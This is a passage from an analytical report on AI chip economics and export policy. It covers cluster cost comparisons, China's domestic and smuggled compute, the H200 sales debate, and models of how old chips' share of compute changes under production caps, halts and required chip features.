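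IFP lists an A100 server at 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about twice the combined speed of its eight chips, which Epoch AI rates at about 310 trillion each. IFP's figure probably includes a mode that skips multiplications by zero, which ordinary training can't rely on. The table uses the lower speed for the A100 and assumes that all three clusters train in 16 bits.

| | B300 | H200 | A100 |
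|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 225,000 | 720,000 |
| Servers | 12,500 | 28,125 | 90,000 |
| Maximum server power | 189 MW | 287 MW | 585 MW |
| Combined memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | 800,000 | 1,080,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Cost relative to the B300 cluster | 1 | 1.45 | 3.0 |

The last row follows IFP's method. In a B300 cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, the network between them for 19% and energy for 10%. An H200 cluster needs 2.25 times as many servers, each renting for about 55% as much, so its servers cost 1.23 times as much in total. Its network costs 2.25 times as much, and its energy 1.52 times:

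0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

IFP rounds this to a premium of about 50%. The same sum for the A100 gives 3.0.

The A100 is at a greater disadvantage if the Blackwell owner trains in 8 bits. The A100 can multiply 8-bit whole numbers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that developers use for training, so it would have to train in 16 bits. The developer would then need 1.44 million A100s drawing 1,170 megawatts, at about six times the cost of using Blackwells. IFP calls 8-bit numbers the leading format for training but also reports that developers trained most models of 2025 in 16 bits, so both comparisons are realistic.

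The A100s need 3.1 times the power, which agrees with Epoch AI's finding that newer Blackwell chips do about three times as much computation per watt. The extra 396 megawatts would cost about $280 million a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. A large developer could afford that, but it would also need a site that can supply 585 megawatts, not counting cooling, nearly twice what Colossus needed in March 2025.

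The A100s together read from memory 1.8 times as fast as the B300s, so memory speed isn't the obstacle. But each A100 has little memory, so the developer has to split the model across more chips, which adds to the traffic between them.

**Links between chips.** In a large training run, groups of chips process different batches of data, then combine their corrections to the model before starting the next step. Adding groups shortens the arithmetic but has little effect on the exchange, which depends mainly on the size of the model and the speed of the links. Suppose a step takes nine seconds of arithmetic and one second of exchange. Using eight times as many chips would cut the arithmetic to 1.1 seconds but leave the exchange at one second, so the run would be only 4.7 times as fast. Developers reduce this slowdown by doing some of the arithmetic and exchange at the same time, and IFP thinks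 most training doesn't need large groups of tightly linked chips. The slowdown is probably modest for H200s and larger for A100s, which have slower links and would have to be used in clusters with over seven times as many chips as a Blackwell cluster.

**Failures.** If GPU-related faults stopped a run as often per chip as they did when Meta trained Llama 3, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about once an hour, and a run on 720,000 would stop every eight minutes. A developer could not restart the whole job that often, so the training software would have to keep running without the failed server.

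Second-hand A100s are cheap, but on IFP's assumptions the networking and energy alone for a cluster of them would cost 1.7 times as much as the entire Blackwell cluster. That estimate is probably too high, because IFP assumes that every chip needs equally expensive networking, whereas slower chips can use slower equipment. Supply is a firmer limit than cost. Buyers' spending on A100s in 2023 would have bought about 170,000 chips at the release price, and the developer in the example needs more than four times that many in one place.

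If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that has the same budget as its rivals but pays 1.45 times as much for compute reaches any given run size about three months after them. With A100s, it is nine or ten months behind, or 16 if its rivals train in 8 bits. A rich developer or a state can therefore afford to be one hardware generation behind. Being two generations behind is a serious handicap, but not an insurmountable one.

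These delays could be underestimates for the newest models. Much of their training consists of generating many attempts at a task and learning from the scores, which is closer to inference than to older forms of training. IFP estimates that Blackwell's inference performance per dollar is between one and five times the H200's. Epoch AI's newer index gives the GB300, a Blackwell chip, eight times the H200's agent capacity per chip. Dividing that by IFP's ratio of rents gives about 4.4 times per dollar, near the top of IFP's range. Hopper chips such as the H200 also can't do 4-bit training. IFP had found no company using Blackwell's full 4-bit speed for training by late 2025, but estimates that if one did, an H200 cluster would be only a fifth as cost-effective.

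### What China has to work with

China is the closest thing to a real test, because its developers have had to train on restricted, smuggled or domestic chips since 2022. Since then, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, runs a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that the site's Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips provide 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Horinger's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, and the site's capital cost was $6.4 billion.

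Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 for a B300 server. Epoch AI's projection for the building due to open there in early 2028, with newer Ascend chips, implies 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China has more computing capacity at Zhangbei, where Epoch AI's site records list an Alibaba data center with about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, or 12% of Colossus 2.

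By IFP's figures, Nvidia's H200 does only about 32% more processing than Huawei's 910C and reads from memory 50% faster. China's difficulty is making enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, up from nearly three, so Nvidia would produce about a hundred times as much compute in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

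Software adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Epoch AI thinks training on Chinese chips is still possible but costs more. There is little public evidence of such training. Among notable developers, Hugging Face could find only Zhipu AI stating in its training documents that it used Huawei's Ascend chips. IFP reports that DeepSeek, under government pressure to use Huawei hardware, failed to complete a training run on it.

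Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China asks whether that is technically plausible. It is plausible on compute alone, because the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month if they matched the 910C and ran as efficiently as H100s. Poor software would lengthen that, perhaps to several months. But parameter count is a poor measure of training compute, so Meituan may not have trained a frontier model even if its claim is true.

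### Smuggled chips

Smuggling gives Chinese developers some of the chips that export rules deny them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the range around this estimate is wide, as noted earlier.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the total. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000.

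The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about what nobody has observed. The listed cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, about 250,000 of them from two alleged schemes. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court.

A total of 660,000 would be about 60% of Colossus 2, which is more than enough for a frontier training run if one developer had all of it. Much of the trade that reporters have seen involves far smaller orders, of 200 or 300 chips and in one case 2,000. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The large alleged schemes are a greater concern for export control because they could send tens of thousands of chips to a single buyer. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that American rules generally allowed until November 2026.

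### The argument over selling H200s

How much it matters to be one generation behind became a policy question with the H200. IFP argues against selling the chip to China in quantity. It estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would receive 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on whether American developers learn to use Blackwell's 4-bit speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar view on the grounds that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

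Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that shutting his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter rules. IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American sales add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's chips. It also expects Beijing to make sure domestic chips have buyers whatever Washington does.

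A January 2026 licensing rule limits H200 shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and gives the US government a 25% cut. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips and had approval for nearly 880,000 by May. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added more than 40% to China's compute, which was about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

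Most of the H200s didn't reach mainland China, and Beijing was largely responsible. It approved imports case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (Financial Express, 2026). The chips in Hong Kong alone have more than seven times Horinger's capacity.

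On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. A day earlier the US government had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Bills before Congress would let it block chip sales to China and would write limits on remote access into law.

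Huang's argument looks weaker after this, because Beijing protected Huawei's market even though American chips could be sold there legally. IFP was right that China would favour domestic chips, but it had expected Chinese companies to still buy H200s in large numbers, since Beijing had not restricted them. Its worst cases depended on those purchases. The sales also used manufacturing capacity that could have made newer chips for American buyers. IFP reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, before it paused production and shifted the capacity to its newest chips.

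### What can make up for weaker chips

The worked example leaves out some of China's advantages. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, places China ahead in energy, the United States and its allies ahead in semiconductors and cloud computing, and the two sides even in AI models.

Cheap electricity saves little. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, running Horinger at full power for a year would cost only about 2% of what the site cost to build. Plentiful electricity matters more, because a developer with inefficient chips needs several times as many megawatts in one place, and American developers struggle to get power connections that large.

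State subsidies can cover the extra cost of using older chips. IFP assumes subsidies of up to $15 billion, enough to pay a 50% premium on $30 billion worth of Blackwell-class computing. But subsidies can't buy chips that haven't been made or that Beijing won't let in, and China's main shortage is of chips and memory.

Huawei is also trying to solve the problem by joining many weaker chips with very fast links so that they work as one large system, a strategy Liao describes in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*. This directly addresses slow data exchange between chips, but it requires more power and hardware. According to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Huawei's CloudMatrix system is about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies can buy, and those companies also invest four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The post still gives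 China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography and American developers run short of power.

More efficient training methods help all developers, including those with weak chips. Rhodium Group found that China has reached parity in models despite its small share of compute, which suggests that training methods matter a lot. The finding is weaker evidence that Chinese chips can train frontier models, because IFP reports that Chinese developers have trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips, some of them smuggled. Developers can also improve their models by learning from a stronger model's outputs.

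DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt data center in Inner Mongolia may be a better test. The company plans a large order of Huawei chips for it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's present efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would supply about 480,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what the world's largest AI data center had in December 2025. To reach that, Huawei would have to deliver about six times the compute it has installed at Horinger.

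## What happens to old chips when new production is controlled

In China, American export rules and Beijing's import approvals determine who gets new foreign chips. Governments could also limit how many chips factories make, or let production grow and regulate what each new chip must contain. Under some of these rules, new chips keep diluting the old ones, while other rules slow or stop the dilution. The calculations below illustrate four such policies and are not forecasts.

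### The share of compute that old chips supply

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of g every year and no chip ever retires. The chips that are more than T years old today are the whole stock of T years ago, which was g^T times smaller than today's. So:

share of compute from chips older than T years = g^(−T)

If capacity doubles every year, chips more than three years old supply 2⁻³, or an eighth, of the total.

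OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in use for several years while its fleet grows, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. Growth alone would have reduced the 2023 chips to about 6% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025, even if it kept all of them and they still ran profitably.

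Growth in capacity mixes dilution with economic obsolescence, because factories ship more chips and better ones. Both dilute the old chips, but better chips also make them worse value. For leading AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* splits the 2.5-fold yearly growth into 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. If chips stopped improving but their number still grew 1.6-fold a year, today's chips would supply 24% of compute after three years, and their owners would have nothing better to replace them with.

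### How fast the stock is growing

Estimates of growth in AI compute depend on the period measured. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes an earlier Epoch AI estimate, gives 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), a period that includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses 3.4-fold, and its *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year.

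The table applies the formula to four growth rates. The two slower rates come from Epoch AI's observations that the biggest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70% a year and that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Share under 1 year old | Under 2 years | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold (higher estimate) | 71% | 91% | 97% |
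| 2.5-fold (growth in sales since 2024) | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1.7-fold (spending rises 70%, chips stop improving) | 41% | 65% | 80% |
| 1.3-fold (spending stays flat, chips improve 30%) | 23% | 41% | 54% |

The formula assumes steady growth, but growth hasn't been steady. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative purchases reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, and that buyers added 2.7 times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Those figures imply that chips more than two years old supplied about 9% of total capacity. The formula gives 16% at 2.5-fold annual growth, so it overstates old chips' share after a surge and would understate it after a slump. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are also rough, with 90% intervals that mostly span a factor of two.

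Chips also start running some time after they are sold. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. A rule that applies at the point of sale therefore affects the number of running chips one or two quarters later.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year probably can't last long. Spending on AI data centers and chips will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If chips get 30% to 50% more cost-effective each year, three more years of 2.5-fold growth would require spending of roughly $5 trillion to $7 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks spending could rise that fast only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Policies that depend on dilution should therefore be judged mainly by the slower growth rates in the table.

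### Requiring a feature in new chips

A rule requiring every new chip to carry an off-switch or a location check covers the compute supplied by chips made since the rule took effect, which is the young chips' share in the table. That share reaches 90% after about two and a half years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but only after nearly nine years if it grows 1.3-fold a year.

A mandatory feature can spread quickly through new chip sales. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it came to supply most of the compute Nvidia sold. Building up a stock of new chips that outweighs the old stock takes longer.

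Chip failures make old chips' share of total compute fall only a little faster, though the effect is larger when production grows slowly. If a fraction r of old chips fails each year and the total stock of compute grows by a factor of g each year, net of failures, chips more than T years old supply a share of ((1 − r)/g)^T. If 9% of old chips fail each year, chips more than three years old supply 5% of compute instead of 6% when the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and 34% instead of 46% when it grows 1.3-fold a year.

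If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, each year of delay before the rule begins makes the uncovered stock 2.5 times as large. One estimate is that chip firms need between 18 months and four years to develop the features. With a delay that long, the uncovered stock would be about 4 to 39 times as large as today's total. Coverage would still pass 90% within three years of the rule's start, but many more uncovered chips would be available for training runs of a fixed size.

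### Freezing output

Freezing chip production slows the decline in existing chips' share of the total stock but doesn't stop it. Suppose a stock of 100 units has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that 60 of the units are less than a year old. If governments hold output at last year's level, factories add 60 units each year. After three years the stock is 280 units, and today's chips supply 36% of it, compared with 6% without the freeze. After five years, they supply 25% with the freeze and 1% without it.

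The share of compute that today's chips keep depends on the rate at which production is frozen. Output rose throughout the year, so the last quarter's pace, equivalent to 82 units a year, was above the year's average. If output were frozen at that pace, today's chips would make up 29% of compute after three years.

Regulators would also have to choose between capping compute, as in the calculation above, and capping the number of chips. A cap on the number of chips is easier to check, but it lets each year's batch be more powerful than the last. Under such a cap, today's chips would fall to 17% of total compute after three years if performance per chip rose 1.6-fold a year, or to 24% if it rose 1.3-fold. Chipmakers would also have a strong reason to build bigger chips, as Nvidia did when it joined two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip.

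An investment slump would have almost the same effect as a cap on the number of new chips. If companies held spending flat and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, today's chips would again supply 24% of compute after three years. Old chips could therefore stay important for years without any new law.

If yearly chip production is frozen, the world's stock of compute grows until yearly failures equal yearly production. The stock levels off at about 6.7 times today's size if 9% of it fails each year, and at only twice today's size if 30% does. Reaching the higher level would take decades, so in the first few years the cap on production matters much more than how long chips last.

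### Stopping production

If factories stop making AI chips, no new chips reduce the existing ones' share of total computing capacity, and that capacity falls only as chips fail. Nobody knows the loss rate well. The table uses the replacement rate for H100s on the Delta system, the rate people wrongly derive from Meta's interruptions, and the rate assumed in the GATE model.

| Yearly losses | Capacity after three years | Capacity after five years | Time to fall by half |
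|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 98% | 96% | no useful estimate |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | about 7 years |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | about 2 years |

If chips failed at a constant 0.8% a year, half would still work after 86 years, which is unrealistic because chips wear out. On the Titan supercomputer, failures peaked at about three and a half years. If instead every chip worked for exactly six years and then failed, a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would consist mostly of new chips when production stopped. It would therefore keep 94% of its capacity after three years, 84% after four, 60% after five and none after six. Capacity could hold up for years and then drop suddenly, and counting failures in the early years would give little warning.

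The largest training runs could keep growing at first after a halt in chip production, because frontier developers use a minority of the world's compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers used less than half. The two companies could still expand by renting chips from other owners, as Anthropic has done by agreeing to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year, they would use all of the world's compute after about 15 months. They would have trouble getting more chips well before then, because Meta and Google need many of theirs to choose which advertisements and videos to show users.

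Control of AI would then pass from whoever regulates chip factories to whoever regulates existing data centers. Regulating those data centers may be easier than it sounds, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a public database of just 86 sites that covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The remaining 56% would be harder to find.

If governments announce a halt to chip production one year in advance and production keeps growing in the meantime, the stock of chips will be 2.5 times as large when the halt begins as it was at the announcement. If 9% of the chips then fail each year, the stock would take almost ten years to shrink back to its size at the announcement.

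### Cutting off one country

The case for production control is strongest when it applies to some countries and not others. Suppose two countries start with equal stocks, and one loses access to all new chips while the other's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years the first country has 6% as much compute as the second, even if all its chips still work. If the second country's stock grows 1.3-fold a year instead, the first has 46% as much. Chip failures of 9% a year would lower these figures only to 5% and 34%.

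China has about 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States about 72%, so by the same arithmetic a complete cut-off would leave China with less than 1% of America's compute after three years. China would still have about two million H100-equivalents. Linked together and running at a useful speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they could do 10²⁷ operations in about six days, which is roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2026. A cut-off can therefore stop a country from competing for the lead while leaving its existing capabilities in place.

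But no cut-off is complete. By the end of 2025, smuggled chips in China made up an estimated 1.5% to 8% of all AI compute sold worldwide. If the first country in the example obtained 1.5% of its rival's new chips each year, it would have 8% of the rival's compute after three years instead of 6%. If it obtained 8%, it would have 14%. The longer a control lasts, the less the starting stock matters, and the closer the ratio of the two countries' compute gets to the share of new chips that leaks through.

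Domestic factories work in the same way as smuggling. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei's output rose from 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025. That growth was slightly faster than the 2.7-fold growth in new capacity worldwide, but Huawei still made only about 4% of the world's new compute in 2025. It also relied on processor dies from TSMC and imported memory until controls tightened. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 chips, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips. The paper suggests that the lower figure may count only chips made entirely within China, in which case most of Huawei's output that year depended on foreign parts.

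A rule that allows the country to buy older designs has a milder effect. President Trump has said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is out, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). A country limited to older designs always pays more for compute than its rivals, but the gap stays constant from year to year if sellers can supply as many chips as it wants.

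### Why scarcity makes old chips valuable again

In the earlier retirement example, a new chip was worth running for 8.3 years, so after three years it has 5.3 years left. If price-performance then starts doubling every five years instead of every 2.5, the chip's remaining economic life doubles to 10.6 years. If new chips stop arriving, its rent stops falling, or rises if demand still grows, and the owner keeps it until it breaks.

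The argument for controlling new production relies on new chips making old ones obsolete, which happens only while someone is still getting new chips. Denying them to one country while others buy freely makes that country's old chips fall further behind, but denying them to everyone stops old chips from becoming obsolete. The tighter a worldwide cap is, the more old chips are worth and the longer their owners keep running them.

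A required feature could have a milder version of the same effect. Customers who dislike a foreign off-switch would pay extra for chips without one, so owners would keep those chips in service longer. The uncovered chips would then end up with the buyers most determined to avoid the rule. Nobody has evidence of how large this premium would be, since no country has yet required such a feature.

### What prices in 2026 show

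Rents on old chips rose in 2026, as the theory predicts when customers can't get new ones. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts into 2028, and that others divided up their rented clusters and sublet them. But the shortage behind these rents came from demand. By Epoch AI's rough estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the number of tokens people want to generate grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to generate them grows 3.4-fold. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* warns that the published rents don't show what caused the rise.

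A legal cap would affect old chips differently from this shortage. Old chips earned more in 2026, but their share of the world's compute kept falling because factories shipped record numbers of new chips. Under a cap, old chips could earn more while their share held steady. High prices also lead suppliers to build more, which tends to end an ordinary shortage. In the United States, the rent on a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Under a cap, suppliers couldn't build more, and high rents could last as long as the law did. But a cap might reduce demand if better models attract new customers and the cap delays those models.

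The 2026 figures also suggest that scarcity raises rents more for newer chips than for very old ones. Between January and October, rents rose 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable, far more than for the H100 or the A100. The A100's reported 9% rise may be too high, because Asianet Newsable describes 9% as the lower end of the gap between actual rents and those expected under a six-year straight-line schedule. A chip with little memory and slow links can't do the work customers want most, even when better chips are scarce.

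China's situation is closer to a legal cap on new chips, although demand there has also grown fast. The price of an eight-chip B300 server has risen much faster in China than in the United States.

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Price in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan ($570,000) | about $500,000 |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 |
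| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | a fifth to a sixth of the Chinese price |

The first two rows come from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Reuters' sources attributed the rise to strong demand and to a crackdown on smuggling, including the March prosecution of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the November figures. Reported American prices for the server vary, and *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) gives a price of only $400,000. The markup grew from almost nothing to five- or sixfold within a year while American buyers could still get the same server, so it must come largely from the restrictions.

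The higher prices in China are harder to trust. At American rental rates, a $3 million server would take six years to earn back its price, before operating costs. 方 reports that B300 servers had sold out in Shenzhen by early December, so few buyers may have paid that much.

The price of the B300, a new chip, shows how a cap affects the chips it restricts. Resellers say buyers who couldn't get one turned to the H200, the H100 and even the A100. Yet old chips don't rent for more in China than elsewhere. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) gives an average of 6.77 yuan an hour for an A100 in the Shanghai region, or a little under $1, compared with $1.02 to $1.58 in the United States in September. H100 rents in China rose 20% to 30% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Chinese sources cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China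 Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*, less than the 40% given in other reports.

Chinese customers had alternatives that a worldwide cap would remove. Until mid-November, they could legally rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. They can also rent Huawei's chips, and Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* describes big Chinese companies scrambling for them. In September, a server with Huawei's 910C rented for 65,000 yuan a month, compared with 82,500 for an H100 server, according to SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. This cheaper option limits what H100 owners can charge.

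Asking prices for old chips are high even though their rents aren't. The same SMM review lists a single 80-gigabyte A100 at 134,000 yuan, or about $19,000, more than an A100 cost when the design came out in 2020. Complete A100 servers are listed at 1.15 million to 1.35 million yuan, so at September rents a buyer would need 31 to 36 months to earn back the price, not counting other costs. A buyer at that price expects a six-year-old design to keep earning rent for at least three more years. SMM doesn't confirm that anyone paid these prices.

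The clearest test so far began on 16 November, when the United States closed China's route to chips through foreign data centers. By early December, B300 rents had risen nearly 10% in China and fallen in the United States, as would be expected from a cap on one country. But these are small changes over a few weeks, and the B300 is the newest chip, so they don't yet show what happens to old ones.

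### Stockpiles, smuggling and repair

Buyers who know a rule is coming have a reason to buy early. If the rule requires a feature on new chips, bringing forward six months of production has the same effect as starting the rule six months late. At 2.5-fold annual growth, coverage after two years falls from 84% to 75%. Factories already limited by memory supply may not be able to make that many extra chips before the deadline. Determined buyers could still outbid others for the last chips without the feature. Coverage would not change, but the buyers of most concern would hold more of the uncovered chips.

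A country facing a cut-off can stockpile chips to delay its decline relative to a rival. If it doubles its stock before the deadline, the delay is about nine months when the rival's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and more than two and a half years when it grows 1.3-fold. Stockpiling therefore does little to offset a control while the industry is booming but much more once growth slows. The country could also stockpile memory and processor pieces, which are smaller and easier to store than servers, if the control covers finished chips but not these parts.

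Smuggling continues, but at higher prices. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, although trade statistics often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Ferreira reports that buyers in Shenzhen can find restricted Nvidia chips by asking the right person. At five or six times the American price, though, a given budget buys only a fifth or a sixth as many servers. Enforcement can therefore reduce a country's compute substantially without stopping the trade.

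Repair would matter most if production stopped. Owners normally throw away a broken old chip because fixing it costs more than the chip will earn. If they couldn't replace it, the repair would become worthwhile, and they could take parts from dead servers. Many of Titan's GPU failures came from a resistor on the circuit board, which suggests that technicians could save some failed GPUs. If repairs returned half of failed chips to service, yearly losses of 9% would fall to 4.5%, and capacity five years after a halt would be 79% of today's instead of 62%. Yearly losses of 30% would fall to 15%, and capacity after five years would be 44% instead of 17%. Nobody has tested whether technicians could repair half of the failures in recent chips, whose processor and memory share one package.

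Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so smuggled chips may go out of use sooner than the same chips elsewhere. That would slightly widen the gap between a country cut off from new chips and its rival.

### If growth or improvement slows

Slower growth weakens every policy that depends on new chips outweighing old ones. The table compares 2.5-fold annual growth with two slower cases. In the 1.7-fold case, companies keep raising spending by 70% a year but chips stop improving. In the 1.3-fold case, spending stays flat but chips keep improving.

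| Policy and measure | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in new chips: coverage after three years | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| Output frozen: share of today's chips after three years | 36% | 45% | 59% |
| Production stopped, 9% losses: capacity after five years, against today | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Production stopped, 9% losses: capacity after five years, against continued growth | 0.6% | 4% | 17% |
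| One country cut off: its compute after three years, against an initially equal rival | 6% | 20% | 46% |

A halt in chip production leaves the same number of working chips regardless of how fast the industry was growing, but it prevents far more future production if growth was fast. This is a reason to halt early if the aim is to limit total compute, and it is also why companies would resist a halt most strongly during a boom.

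The middle column separates the two effects most clearly. When no better chips are on sale, an old chip keeps its rental price unless production grows faster than demand, and its owner runs it until it fails. But it still matters less over time because new chips outnumber it. A feature requirement therefore still works fairly well, covering 80% of compute in three years.

The lead a seller keeps by exporting only older chip designs to a rival depends almost entirely on how fast new designs improve. At the recent pace, a buyer two years behind gets about 45% as much compute for the same money. If price-performance doubled only every five years, that buyer would get about 76% as much, and the seller would have to limit the number of chips it exports to keep a meaningful lead.
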